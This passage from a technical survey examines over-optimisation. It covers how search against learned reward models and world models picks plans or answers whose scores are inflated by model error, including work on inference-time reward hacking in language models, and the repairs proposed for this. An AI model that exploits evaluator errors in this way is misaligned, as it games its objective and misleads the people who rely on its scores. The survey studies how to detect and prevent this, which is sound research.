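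predicted gain − true gain = average of (wᵢ − 1)eᵢ.

Because wᵢ − 1 averages zero, an error common to all proposals drops out, and eᵢ can be replaced by its deviation from the average error. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the average of a product to the product of the two root-mean-square sizes, so

|predicted gain − true gain| ≤ σₑ · s.

Here σₑ is the standard deviation of the errors across the proposals. The quantity s is the square root of the average of (wᵢ − 1)² and measures how far the weights are from being equal. If the planner splits its weight evenly among the best k proposals, s is √(N/k − 1). The guaranteed gain is the predicted gain minus σₑs. Bakshi and Bose show that no better guarantee is possible without knowing more about the errors.

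Suppose that 256 proposals have normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 1, and that the errors have a standard deviation of 0.5.

| Weight spread over | Predicted gain | Distance s | Largest possible error | Guaranteed gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The best 1 | 2.83 | 15.97 | 7.98 | −5.2 |
| The best 16 | 1.95 | 3.87 | 1.94 | 0.0 |
| The best 64 | 1.27 | 1.73 | 0.87 | +0.4 |
| The best 128 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.50 | +0.3 |
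| All 256 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The −5.2 is for an extreme case in which nearly all the error is on the plan the planner picks. If the errors were normal and independent of the true returns, the top plan would really be worth about 2.1, and picking it would be the best policy in the table. The two assumptions lead to opposite advice, and the reason for caution is that planners search for the plans with the largest errors. More proposals make the guarantee worse. With 10,000 proposals, the top score averages 3.85, but the largest possible error is 50.

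Bakshi and Bose prove that weights of the form max(0, (Ĵᵢ − c)/λ) give the largest guarantee, slightly larger than spreading the weight evenly over the top quarter. These weights are zero below a cut-off c and rise linearly with the score above it. The best temperature λ is the one at which λs equals the error spread. In the example, these weights ignore the lowest 60% of proposals and guarantee about 0.53. If the errors vary as much as the scores do, the best guarantee is zero, and the planner should not search.

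On data from 2,042 simulated states, a planner that knew the true error spread and used this rule never did worse than equal weights. Standard hard search gained more on average in ten of the thirteen settings, but in its worst state it lost between 1.6 and 8 standard deviations. A robot that replans 150 times per episode has many chances to meet such a state.

The experiments also suggest where over-optimisation begins. Bakshi and Bose plotted true return against √KL, where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of how far the weights have moved. The return peaked at a √KL of about 1.2 on HalfCheetah and about 1.0 on Hopper, but fell from the start on the drawer and the plate. Spreading weight evenly over the best k of N proposals gives a KL of ln(N/k), so a √KL of 1.2 corresponds to roughly the best quarter.

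### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor had proposed a rule much like "choose among the best 64" in work presented in 2016. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explains her motivation with the example of an agent told to make money on the stock market, which has no reason to avoid causing a crash because its utility function does not account for crashes. Under her rule, an agent called a *quantilizer* starts from a base distribution of actions that the designers consider reasonably safe, such as human behaviour, ranks the actions by utility, and draws at random from the top fraction q instead of always taking the single best action.

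This limits harms that nobody wrote down. Let c(a) be any cost that is never negative. A quantilizer makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution, so

expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (expected cost of the base distribution) / q.

If one base action in 1,000 causes a disaster, drawing from the top quarter causes one in at most 0.4% of choices. By the same reasoning, executing the best-scored of 256 samples could cause one in as many as 26% of choices. *when to use quantilization*, a post on the forum LessWrong, restates Taylor's further result that quantilizing obtains the highest expected utility of any rule that raises no action's probability by more than a factor of 1/q.

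The cost bound doesn't require an estimate of the evaluator's error, which makes it attractive when the evaluator is poorly understood. However, it requires a safe base distribution, and it weakens when the agent chooses repeatedly. An agent that quantilizes each of T successive actions can make a particular sequence up to (1/q)ᵀ times as likely. With q at one quarter, ten steps allow a factor of about a million. An agent could quantilize over whole plans instead, but a robot that replans at every step still chooses repeatedly. The bound also assumes that the agent executes one of the sampled actions, but MPPI executes an average of the samples, which may resemble none of them.

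### Comparing the repairs

Bakshi and Bose tried several ways to make hard search safe. The *cautious ensemble* trains five reward models from different random starting points and scores each plan by their average minus one standard deviation, so a plan loses points when the five disagree on it. The *calibrated temperature* applies the optimal weights derived above, with an error spread estimated from 100 pairs of the planner's own proposals. Someone ranks each pair, and the share c that the reward model orders the same way gives an estimated correlation of sin(π(c − ½)). At c = 0.75 this is 0.71, and at c = 0.5 or below the planner does not search. For the table below, the pairs were ranked by true return instead of by a person. The table also includes an automatic temperature, which needs no ranked pairs, for comparison. Numbers in brackets are successful runs.

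| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Drawer, synthetic labels | Drawer, human labels | Plate, synthetic labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard search, no repair | 262 | 356 | 504 (11/20) | 216 (0/20) | 436 (15/20) |
| Cautious ensemble | 295 | 374 | 801 (10/10) | 261 (1/10) | 406 (8/10) |
| Automatic temperature | 521 | 569 | 650 (7/10) | 262 (0/10) | 662 (10/10) |
| Calibrated temperature | 357 | 539 | 840 (50/50) | 852 (50/50) | 959 (50/50) |
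| Equal weights, no search | 233 | 418 | 852 (10/10) | 852 (10/10) | 1,051 (10/10) |

The cautious ensemble recovered performance on the drawer task with synthetic labels but helped little elsewhere. Bakshi and Bose suggest that the failures had different causes. On the drawer task with synthetic labels, hard search raised the reward model's estimate of the executed episode while the true return fell, which suggests that the arm was reaching states the model overrates. The five models disagree about such states, so penalizing disagreement lowers their scores. On the plate task and with human labels, the model's estimate fell along with the true return, which looks more like the optimizer's curse. Each plan looked good when chosen, but the advantage vanished at the next replanning. The five models share that kind of error because they learned from the same labels. Their disagreement understated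 the true error spread by a factor of up to 2.8.

The calibrated temperature was the safest repair, but on the arm this was mostly because it limited the search. With human labels it did not search at all and scored exactly the same as equal weights. On both arm tasks in the table it scored lower than the cloned policy without planning. Across the table's five columns, it beat the cloned policy only on Hopper, 539 to 502. The results are therefore better evidence that a planner can detect an untrustworthy reward model than that it can benefit from one. One hundred pairs is also a small sample. Near c = 0.5, the standard error of the estimated correlation is about 0.16, more than twice the correlation of 0.07 measured for the drawer model.

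The quality of the calibration depends on who ranks the pairs. When one author ranked them for a reward model trained on that author's own labels, the rule relied too heavily on the model, and the robot opened the drawer in only 5 of 10 runs. When the other author ranked them, the planner hardly searched and the robot succeeded in all ten. Random mistakes lower the labeller's agreement with the reward model and make the planner more cautious, which is safer. But a mistake that the labeller shares with the model, such as counting a hand hovering near the handle as progress, raises the agreement and makes the planner less cautious, so the calibration reinforces the error instead of revealing it.

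Ties also made the calibration worse. Both authors answered "can't tell" on about 70% of the calibration pairs, which left only the easy ones. After correcting for ties, the first author's calibration again gave ten successes in ten runs, so shared bias may have been only part of the problem. The comparison rests on two people, one task and ten runs per condition.

Improving the reward model itself worked best on the drawer task, the only task on which Bakshi and Bose tested this repair. They trained a model on 250 of the 500 synthetic comparisons, let the planner search against it, and used the other 250 to compare clips from the resulting episodes. With the same total number of labels, hard search then scored 834 instead of 504. Adding the cautious ensemble raised the score to 975, with ten successes in ten attempts. That is higher than the cloned policy's 898 and roughly equal to the score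 with 2,000 ordinary labels.

### When best-of-N must fail in language models

Most of the theory of over-optimisation comes from language models, where the counterpart of hard search is *best-of-N* sampling. The model writes N answers to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the user receives the highest-scoring one. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured over-optimisation by using a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgement and training a second reward model on its labels. As selection by the second model's score became stronger, the gold score first rose and then levelled off or fell.

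Suppose that answers in the lower half of the reward model's ranking are worth 0, answers between the 50th and 90th percentiles are worth 1, and the top tenth are worth 0 despite their high scores. The highest-scoring of N answers is then worth 1 with probability 0.9ᴺ − 0.5ᴺ, so expected true reward is 0.40 for a single answer, 0.60 for three, 0.19 for 16 and less than 0.01 for 50. In general, true reward must rise and later fall as N grows if the higher-scoring of two answers is better on average than a random answer, and the very highest-scoring answers are worth less than the higher-scoring of two is on average.

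*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) states a theorem that, as N grows, expected true reward can only rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The theorem covers any bounded true reward, which is too broad. If the top 0.1% of answers in the example are instead worth 1, expected reward is 0.61 at N = 3, 0.05 at N = 50 and 0.99 at N = 5,000, so it changes direction twice. For best-of-N, the theorem holds when true reward changes direction at most once as the score increases. In that case an engineer can look for a single best N, and Khalaf and colleagues give a procedure for finding it, although it needs a sample of answers whose true reward is known.

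Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, put a limit on the loss. Let ε be the reward model's root-mean-square error on ordinary answers. Let C, the coverage, measure how much more often a good comparison policy gives its answers than the base model does. With rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, best-of-N falls short of the comparison policy by at most

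C/N + ε√N.

As N grows, the first term shrinks because the samples are more likely to include a good answer, and the second grows because they are also more likely to include a badly overrated one. With C = 10 and ε = 0.01, the sum is 0.2 at N = 100 and 1 at N = 10,000, where the bound no longer guarantees anything. Huang and colleagues also construct cases in which the loss does grow like ε√N, so the second term is not just a weakness of the proof.

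Their alternative is *pessimism*, giving less credit to answers whose scores are less certain. The algorithm draws its answer from the base model's distribution multiplied by max(0, (score − c)/β), the same form of weighting that Bakshi and Bose found optimal for the robot planner. The constant β limits how far the result can move from the base model, however many samples the algorithm draws. With a well-chosen β, the shortfall is at most about ε√C, or 0.03 in the example, and extra samples never weaken this guarantee. Performance can still fall if it starts above the guaranteed level, and the ideal β depends on ε and C, which are usually unknown.

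Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, question whether the pessimistic algorithm is needed, noting that a well-tuned best-of-N mostly did better in practice. They measure success by win rate, the probability that the chosen answer beats one from the base model, and prove that best-of-N with the right N is optimal by this measure up to a logarithmic factor. Best-of-N still fails when N is too large. Their fix is to sample N answers and return a random one from the top N/M, with M fixed. This is in effect a quantilizer with q = 1/M, and its guarantee does not decay as N grows.

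The disagreement is about how to measure loss. An error on a very rare answer hardly changes the win rate, however bad the answer is, but it can dominate the expected reward. Win rate suits a chatbot whose worst reply is dull, but expected reward is more relevant for a robot that can break something, and the argument for pessimism is stronger there.

Limits of this kind restrain all unusual answers, including good ones. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) instead lowers each answer's score according to how unfamiliar it looks. A small network is trained to reproduce the reward model's internal activations on ordinary answers. The network predicts poorly on unfamiliar answers, and the size of its error is the penalty. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, plain best-of-N peaked at 79.3% correct and fell to 71.5% at N = 512. With the penalty, accuracy at N = 512 was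 81.1%.

On BigBench-Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks far from the mathematics the small network was trained on, plain best-of-N fell to 1.7% at N = 512. Choosing by the penalised score reached 11.0%, and choosing the most familiar-looking answer while ignoring the reward model's score reached 22.1%. The penalty helped there mainly by overriding reward scores that were worse to follow than to ignore, much as the calibrated robot planner did best when it didn't search. The proof that the method beats best-of-N covers only a simplified linear setting.

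More labelled comparisons also allow more search, but the gain grows slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on the achievable gain that grows like √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence from the base model. Increasing M from 600 to 300,000, the range they tested with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, raises √log M by only about 40%. The formula fits their measurements well, though for the smallest reward models a plain log M fits about as well. It also implies that the limit stops rising once K exceeds roughly log M, so the amount of search should depend on the number of comparisons.

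The drawer results were similar. The benefit of a little search grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of labels and became positive at about 1,200 labels. On the plate, 2,000 labels were still not enough, and hard search cut the return from 977 to 319. Bakshi and Bose prove that, when rewards are linear in known features, the number of labels sufficient for safe search is proportional to how much more widely the proposals vary than the labelled clips. A planner that proposes unfamiliar movements therefore needs more labels, unless the labelled clips come from the movements it proposes.

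## Search through learned world models: when more planning gives worse plans

In most of Bakshi and Bose's tests, the true simulator predicted the outcomes. A robot that plans from camera images usually has no such simulator, so a learned world model must predict each candidate's outcome. The evaluator can be as simple as a measure of how far the predicted outcome is from a picture of the goal. The planner still picks the candidates with the best scores, but when a candidate scores better than it should, the cause is now usually a wrong prediction.

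### Planning towards a goal image

A *latent world model* predicts a compressed description of a future image, because predicting every pixel takes a lot of computation and is mostly unnecessary. An encoder Φ turns an image o into a list of numbers z, the latent state, and a predictor f computes the next latent state from the current one and an action. In *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025) keep a pretrained encoder fixed and train only the predictor, making f(Φ(oₜ), aₜ) as close as possible to Φ(oₜ₊₁) on recorded transitions.

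Planning then has four steps:

1. The agent encodes the current image as z₁ and an image of the goal as z*.
2. For each candidate sequence a₁, …, a_H, it applies the predictor repeatedly: ẑ₂ = f(z₁, a₁), ẑ₃ = f(ẑ₂, a₂), and so on.
3. It computes the predicted cost ĉ = ‖ẑ_{H+1} − z*‖², the squared distance between the last imagined state and the goal. Lower is better.
4. It changes the candidates to lower the cost and returns to step 2.

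The evaluator consists of the encoder and the distance formula, both of which are frozen. The predictor was trained to be accurate on single recorded steps, but the planner uses it to predict long sequences that nobody has recorded.

Most planners carry out step 4 with the *cross-entropy method*, or CEM. In a typical setting, CEM draws 300 action sequences from a bell-shaped distribution, keeps the 30 with the lowest predicted cost, and shifts and narrows the distribution to fit those 30. After 30 iterations, the agent executes the mean of the final distribution. CEM simulates 9,000 sequences in total, but it selects for low predicted cost much more strongly than taking the best of 9,000 random sequences would, because each iteration samples around the best sequences from the previous one.

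The alternative is gradient descent. Since the predictor is a neural network, the planner can calculate how a small change to each action would change ĉ, and adjust all the actions in the direction that lowers it. Each adjustment needs only one simulated sequence. On PushT, a task in which the agent pushes a T-shaped block into position, Agrawal and colleagues took from seconds to a couple of minutes to optimise a plan this way, while CEM took from a few minutes to over half an hour.

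### How longer search lost solved problems

Researchers usually run a planner for its full number of iterations and test only the final plan. In the preprint *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) executed the plan after every iteration. In their Wall task, an agent has to get from one room to another through a door. With DINO-WM, a publicly released world model, CEM solved 56% of 148 problems after 11 iterations, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60. The predicted cost fell throughout, but the true cost, the same distance measured on the image the agent actually reached, began to rise after iteration 11.

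Tian and colleagues call a plan *adversarial* if the model predicts that it will reach the goal but the agent misses the goal when executing it. The name comes from image recognition, where optimising an image until a classifier labels it a cat with high confidence can produce a pattern of coloured blocks. A planner's *adversarial rate* is the share of the problems it solved at some iteration that its final plan fails to solve. On Wall, CEM solved 122 problems at some iteration, but its final plan failed on 64 of them, a rate of 52%.

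| Task | World model | Planner | Adversarial rate | Solved problems that the final plan failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | DINO-WM | MPPI | 68% | 75 of 111 |
| Wall | DINO-WM | CEM | 52% | 64 of 122 |
| Reacher | LeWM | CEM | 47% | 64 of 137 |
| Wall | JEPA-WM | MPPI | 32% | 35 of 110 |
| Cube | LeWM | MPPI | 17% | 25 of 151 |
| Cube | LeWM | CEM | 16% | 25 of 152 |
| Wall | JEPA-WM | CEM | 14% | 15 of 104 |
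| PushT | LeWM | CEM | 8% | 15 of 178 |
| TwoRoom | LeWM | CEM | 7% | 12 of 165 |
| TwoRoom | LeWM | MPPI | 7% | 13 of 185 |
| PushT | JEPA-WM | CEM | 6% | 3 of 48 |
| PushT | DINO-WM | CEM | 0% | 0 of 46 |
| PointMaze | DINO-WM | CEM | 0% | 0 of 50 |

LeWM and JEPA-WM are two other released world models. In Cube, a robot arm moves a cube. In Reacher, the agent controls an arm's joints. TwoRoom and PointMaze are navigation tasks. Seven of the thirteen combinations lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved, and the other six lost at most 8%. These seven cover all three world models and both planners, so the problem is not specific to CEM.

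The rate probably includes some luck, because a plan that changes over 30 iterations may hit the goal once by chance and then miss it again. Tian and colleagues note that on every problem where they could compare the two, the failing final plan had a lower predicted cost than the earlier successful one. That is weak evidence, because the search cut predicted costs by a factor of 30 or more, so nearly any late plan would score lower than nearly any early one. The rise in true cost on Wall is more convincing. Overall success fell only slightly on Cube, from 68% to 64%, and on TwoRoom, from 80% to 77%.

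The large loss on Wall comes from a mismatch in the released training data, where the agent moves two units per unit of action in the images but only one unit in the stored positions. DINO-WM learned both rates, so it underestimates by half how far an action changes the position. CEM's adversarial plans exploit this with oversized actions. When Tian and colleagues fine-tuned the model on corrected positions, CEM's success rose to 82% and its adversarial rate fell to 5%. The same fine-tuning on the uncorrected positions had almost no effect. The underestimate had not shown up in the model's validation loss, the usual check on prediction accuracy.

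Replanning also hides much of the damage. The standard test on Wall stops each search after ten iterations, just before the plans get worse, and lets the agent plan again from where it ends up. With this setup, CEM solved 88% of the problems with two plans. Replanning doesn't help a robot that can't recover from a bad first plan, for example because it has dropped the glass.

Tian and colleagues also measured how reliable CEM's scores were as the search went on. They executed 50 candidates from the same iteration and compared predicted with true costs. At iteration 10, the difference in true cost between two candidates was about 85% of the difference in predicted cost. At iteration 20, it was 44%. This share corresponds to the reliability in Hu and Tang's formula for the winner's curse. They treat reliability as constant, but here it fell by about half during a single search.

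Agrawal and colleagues seem to contradict these results. They found that gradient descent produced a large gap between predicted and true cost, while CEM produced almost none. But they measured the gap on PointMaze with DINO-WM, one of the two combinations on which CEM lost no performance in Tian and colleagues' tests. CEM's apparent robustness may therefore depend on the task and model rather than on the method itself.

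### Why novelty scores missed the failures

If adversarial plans lead to unfamiliar states, the agent could in principle reject any plan whose imagined states look unlike the training data. Tian and colleagues tested several *novelty scores* that measure this difference. They used problems that CEM had already solved and classed each later plan as either still working or adversarial. They report how often a random adversarial plan gets a higher novelty score than a random working one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect score gives 1.

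| Score | Wall | Cube |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted cost | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Distance from the last imagined state to the nearest training example | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Best of several other novelty scores | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Better of two scores based on the size of the actions | 0.63 | 0.56 |

The novelty scores fail because the planner searches for actions whose imagined ending is close to the goal image, which is an ordinary picture of the task. An adversarial plan therefore ends in an imagined state that looks familiar. On Wall, the imagined endings of all but one of the adversarial plans were as close to the training data as real images are. The actions would not lead to those states, but a score computed only from the imagined state can't detect that. This weakness is more serious when the wrong prediction hides a collision rather than a missed goal.

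Restricting the actions helps only partly. Clipping every action to the range found in the training data cut the adversarial rate on Wall from 52% to 37%. On Cube, where only 3% of the actions were out of range before clipping, the rate stayed at 16%. Each action in those plans was within the training range, but the model mispredicted their combined effect.

### The round-trip check

A plan, unlike a picture, includes the actions that are supposed to produce the imagined states. Tian and colleagues use these actions in their *round-trip check*. They train a small network on real data to estimate the action that led from one latent state to the next (inverse dynamics). During planning, the network estimates the actions from the imagined states. If these estimates differ from the planned actions, the plan and its predicted outcome are inconsistent.

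The world models in these experiments predict one state for every block of five actions, and many sequences of five actions can lead to the same state. For an agent that moves along a line, steps of 3, −1, 0, 2 and 1 end in the same position as five steps of 1. The states before and after the block determine only the sum of the steps, so a network that predicts the individual steps from those states can do no better than output their average.

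A check on individual actions can therefore penalise the wrong plan. Suppose a sound plan contains the uneven steps above, and the imagined states correctly show a move of 5. The network infers five steps of 1, so the squared errors add up to 4 + 4 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 10. An adversarial plan contains five steps of 2, but the imagined states still show a move of only 5. The network again infers five steps of 1, so the squared errors add up to only 5 and the adversarial plan scores better. If the check compares sums instead, the sound plan has an error of 0 and the adversarial plan has an error of (10 − 5)² = 25.

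Tian and colleagues prove that the error on individual actions splits into two parts, one for the sum of the actions and one for how the actions vary around their average. If the states determine only the sum, the second part penalises sound plans however good the network is. On TwoRoom, their network explained 96% of the variance in the sums but predicted single actions no better than guessing the average action would.

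The planner adds the read-back error r to the predicted cost:

new cost = ĉ + β · (σ(ĉ)/σ(r)) · r.

The two standard deviations σ, taken over the current candidates, put cost and error on the same scale. The check penalizes a plan with high error but does not veto it, because a lower predicted cost can compensate. With β = 1, an error one standard deviation higher is offset by a predicted cost one standard deviation lower.

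| Method | Wall | Cube | TwoRoom |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEM, 30 iterations | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| CEM, stopped at its best iteration | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| CEM with clipped actions | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| CEM with a check on single actions | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| CEM with the round-trip check | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| CEM with replanning | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| CEM with replanning and the round-trip check | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.87 |

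On Wall, the check raised the success rate of a single plan from 0.39 to 0.76 and cut the adversarial rate to 10%. That is close to the 0.82 success rate of the model with corrected labels, even though the check was trained without any knowledge of the error. Early stopping can't match it, even with the best iteration picked in hindsight, because different problems need different amounts of search. CEM solved 82% of the Wall problems at some iteration, but at most 56% at any single iteration. Penalising disagreement among five predictors, much like the cautious ensemble of reward models, reached 0.61. The check's largest gain was for MPPI on Wall with JEPA-WM, from 0.56 to 0.94. The check added between 0.2% and 3.1% to planning time.

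On the six combinations with low adversarial rates, the check brought no significant gain, and success sometimes fell, for instance from 0.67 to 0.52 on PushT with JEPA-WM and from 1.00 to 0.92 on PointMaze. Tian and colleagues recommend first measuring the adversarial rate on about 50 problems and adding the check only where the rate is high. With 30 iterations, this takes up to 1,500 executions, each from a restored starting state, which is easy in a simulator but laborious on a real robot. The check also works better on tasks in which actions add up. On Reacher, where the actions are joint torques, it raised success only from 0.37 to 0.41.

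The inverse-dynamics check is itself a frozen learned function, and the planner now searches for plans that satisfy it. Although the check made the planner much less prone to over-optimisation, doubling the search to 60 iterations on Wall still lowered success from 0.76 to 0.65 with the check in place.

### Comparing plans is easier than optimising them

Tian and colleagues corrected the score without changing the search. In their preprint on CriticJEPA, Liu and colleagues instead replaced most of the search and kept the score. They worked with H-JEPA, a hierarchical world model whose upper levels set subgoals and lowest level selects movements. In their main test, a simulated four-legged robot walks through a maze using an overhead view. The original planner takes up to 90 gradient steps at each level.

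Those steps soon stopped helping. Over 720 planning situations, the first ten steps cut the true distance to the subgoal from 25.3 to 23.0. It was 22.8 after 30 steps and 23.4 after 90. The predicted distance kept falling, so its *optimism*, the amount by which it understated the true distance, nearly doubled from 8.6 to 16.7.

Liu and colleagues then tested whether the same frozen model could still tell good plans from bad ones. At 300 saved states, they executed eight candidate plans from each of three sources: action sequences recorded in similar states, proposals from a network trained to suggest actions for a given goal, and the top-scoring plan from each of eight gradient searches.

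| Source of candidates | Rank correlation of predicted and true distance | Model picks the best of eight | True distance of the pick | Average optimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded actions | 0.41 | 27% | 30.1 | 1.9 |
| Learned proposals | 0.28 | 22% | 23.0 | 1.2 |
| Winners of gradient search | −0.03 | 12% | 24.3 | 17.4 |

Random choice would pick the best of eight 12.5% of the time, so the model ranked the search winners no better than chance. This may be partly because the winners were more alike in quality than the recorded actions, and so harder to rank. But that similarity would not explain why the model's predictions were so much more optimistic for the winners.

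The model's ranking was most accurate for recorded actions, yet selecting from them gave the worst outcome, because the recordings were chosen without regard to the goal and few of them led towards it. An accurate ranking is useful only if some of the candidates are good. *Learning Intrinsic Dynamics in Latent World Models* (2026), another preprint, adds that a rank correlation describes the whole set of candidates, whereas CEM uses only those with the lowest predicted cost. A model could rank the full set well and still be wrong about the candidates that CEM keeps.

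A short calculation shows why optimisation requires more of a model than comparison. Let C be the true cost of a plan a and let ε be the model's optimism, so that the predicted cost is C(a) − ε(a). A gradient planner moves in the direction

−∇(C − ε) = −∇C + ∇ε.

The first term improves the plan, while the second makes the model's predictions more optimistic. If changing the actions in some direction barely affects the true outcome, the planner follows only the second term in that direction.

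Comparison depends only on values. Suppose that b is the best plan in a fixed set and the model selects c. Then c has a predicted cost no higher than b's, and rearranging gives

C(c) − C(b) ≤ ε(c) − ε(b).

The loss can't exceed the difference in optimism between two plans in the set. An optimiser's set contains every plan it can reach, so ε can vary far more.

Suppose that a plan is a single number a, its true cost is (a − 1)², and the model underestimates that cost by 0.1 · sin(50a). The predicted cost is never off by more than 0.1. A planner that ranks the eleven candidates 0, 0.2, 0.4, …, 2 by predicted cost picks a = 0.8, which has a true cost of 0.04. But the slope of the error reaches 5, while the slope of the true cost near a = 0 is about −2. Gradient descent from a = 0 with small steps therefore gets stuck near a = 0.04, where the true cost is still 0.92.

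CriticJEPA therefore uses the world model mainly to rank proposals. Its proposal network learns from recorded movements by treating the state each movement reached as if it had been the goal. The planner samples up to a few hundred proposals at each level, the frozen world model scores them, and the agent follows the best. In an extended version, the planner adjusts each proposal with a few gradient steps before choosing one, with a penalty for moving away from the original proposal.

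| Planner | Success in the maze | Planning compute per episode, in trillions of operations |
|---|---|---|
| Original gradient search | 67.6% | 131 |
| One proposal, no ranking | 44.7% | 0.25 |
| Ranked proposals | 78.7% | 1.62 |
| Ranked proposals after five gradient steps | 89.1% | 5.11 |

Ranking alone raised success by 34 percentage points over using a single proposal, a comparison that isolates the evaluator's contribution. Adding a few gradient steps raised success further, but adding many helped less. In tests on one of the models, success was 84.0% without gradient steps, 94.7% with two, and 90.7% with 20. Starting the original search from five times as many random plans at the lowest level did not help.

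The benefit of ranking depends on the quality of the proposals. On a cube-moving task, a single proposal already succeeded every time, so ranking could not improve the result. A version with five gradient steps and fewer proposals succeeded 92% of the time. On the hardest version of PushT, the best variant reached only 22.7%. All the tests were in simulation, and the training recordings covered the same environments.

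### Filtering out impossible plans

Some planners generate the imagined states and the actions together. A diffusion planner, for example, gradually turns random noise into a complete trajectory that resembles the recorded ones. A learned value function then ranks the generated trajectories. The highest-ranked one may contain steps that no action could produce, such as a path straight through a wall.

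Lu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Diffusion Planners by Self-Supervised Action Gating with Energies*, add a test of feasibility to this ranking. Their method, SAGE, trains a separate predictor f on recorded data and uses it to calculate a *consistency energy* for the first K steps of each trajectory:

E = average over the first K steps of ‖f(zₖ, aₖ) − zₖ₊₁‖₁.

Here zₖ₊₁ is the next encoded state in the candidate trajectory, and the double bars stand for the sum of absolute differences. SAGE discards the 20% of candidates with the highest energy, then executes the first action of the remaining candidate for which value minus 0.1 · E is largest. The first stage works like a veto, but its threshold is relative, so four-fifths of the candidates pass even if all of them are impossible.

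SAGE improved the average score over 18 standard tasks from 95.6 to 97.7, with 500 episodes per task. The largest gain was on one kitchen task, from 90.0 to 96.6, and the gain on a group of simple mazes was not statistically significant. In slides for a 2026 conference, Lu and colleagues report that planning took about 4% to 9% longer. Stricter filtering made the results worse because it also removed valuable plans. Checking 20 or more steps instead of ten also made them worse, because the predictor's errors build up.

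Lu and colleagues report that the energy detects faulty transitions with a score of about 0.98, where guessing gives 0.5, in a test that shuffled the actions in recorded data. This is easier than detecting plans that a search has optimised. SAGE also needs the imagined states to come from a different network than the one that checks them. In a planner like CEM with DINO-WM, the predictor computes each state as f(zₖ, aₖ), so using it for the energy as well would give zero for every plan. The round-trip check avoids this by running from states to actions.

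In *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning*, Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues (2025) study agents that imagine distant subgoals and then try to reach them. They distinguish two kinds of impossible subgoal. Some could never occur, such as a picture of the game board with no player on it. Others are real states that the agent can no longer reach. In a test game, the player collects a sword and a shield and can't put them down again, so after picking up the sword, the player can't reach any state without it. Such a state looks normal and the agent may have been in it a minute earlier, so no novelty score computed from the imagined state alone could reject it.

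Zhao and colleagues therefore train an evaluator that looks at the current state s together with the subgoal g. It estimates D, the number of steps the agent needs to get from s to g, using the rule

D(s, g) = 1 + D(s′, g),

where s′ is the next state. D is 0 once the agent has reached g and infinite if the episode ends first. For a subgoal that the agent never reaches, each update adds another step, so the estimate keeps growing. The network gives a probability for each number of steps, which allows the agent to reject any subgoal that it is unlikely to reach in time. The fallback is to generate another subgoal or to explore at random.

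The choice of training data is crucial, because an evaluator trained only on subgoals the agent reached never learns to recognize unreachable ones. Half of the training examples use a subgoal from the same episode, a quarter use one from other episodes of the same task, and a quarter use one proposed by the agent's own generator. With this evaluator, two planning agents pursued fewer impossible subgoals and did better on unfamiliar game boards. One of them, LEAP, uses CEM to assemble chains of subgoals, and a chain fails if any subgoal in it is impossible.

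This evaluator learns alongside the agent and is trained on new subgoals as the generator begins to propose them. A frozen evaluator would have to judge new subgoals using only earlier data. The results therefore show that rejecting unreachable subgoals is useful, but not that an evaluator could keep doing so after its training stops.

### Retraining the world model

Another remedy is to fix the predictions. Agrawal and colleagues retrained a world model on the planner's own trajectories, the repair that had helped Bakshi and Bose's drawer robot most. They planned with gradient descent, executed the plans in the simulator, and retrained the predictor on the actual outcomes. The table gives success rates in percent, with replanning.

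| Task | Gradient planning, original model | After retraining on the planner's trajectories | After adversarial training | CEM, original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | 76 | 76 | 92 | 92 |
| Wall | 80 | 80 | 96 | 82 |
| PointMaze | 68 | 88 | 98 | 92 |

Retraining on the planner's trajectories had no effect on two of the three tasks. Adversarial training worked much better, although it used no new data. For each recorded transition, Agrawal and colleagues found the small change to the state and action that most increased the prediction error. They then trained the model to predict the original next state from the changed state and action.

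The gradient calculation suggests a reason for the difference. New data correct the model's errors on plans the search has already tried, but the search can then follow another misleading gradient. Adversarial training makes predictions change less abruptly as the actions change, so there are fewer misleading gradients to follow. In plots of the predicted cost around a plan, adversarial training made the surface visibly smoother and retraining on the planner's trajectories did not, which supports this explanation. However, adversarial training has a built-in inaccuracy, because a slightly different action normally does lead to a slightly different state. Agrawal and colleagues found that performance can suffer if the adversarial changes are too large.

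A model can also learn to compare actions directly. *Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models* (2026), a preprint, adds training on comparisons between the action taken and alternatives. This brought the predicted cost closer to the real outcome and improved planning with two existing world models.

### What theory says about imperfect models

Better training reduces a world model's errors but doesn't remove them, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* asks whether any remaining error must lead to wrong choices. The paper's main theorem proves that every imperfect model reverses the true order of some pair of policies, under these assumptions:

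- The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, every state is reachable, and later rewards count for less.
- The agent can choose from a continuous range of policies. Formally, the set of policies contains an open subset, so that for some policy every sufficiently small adjustment is also available.
- Both in reality and in the model, some policies are better than others.
- The model doesn't rank all policies exactly as reality does.

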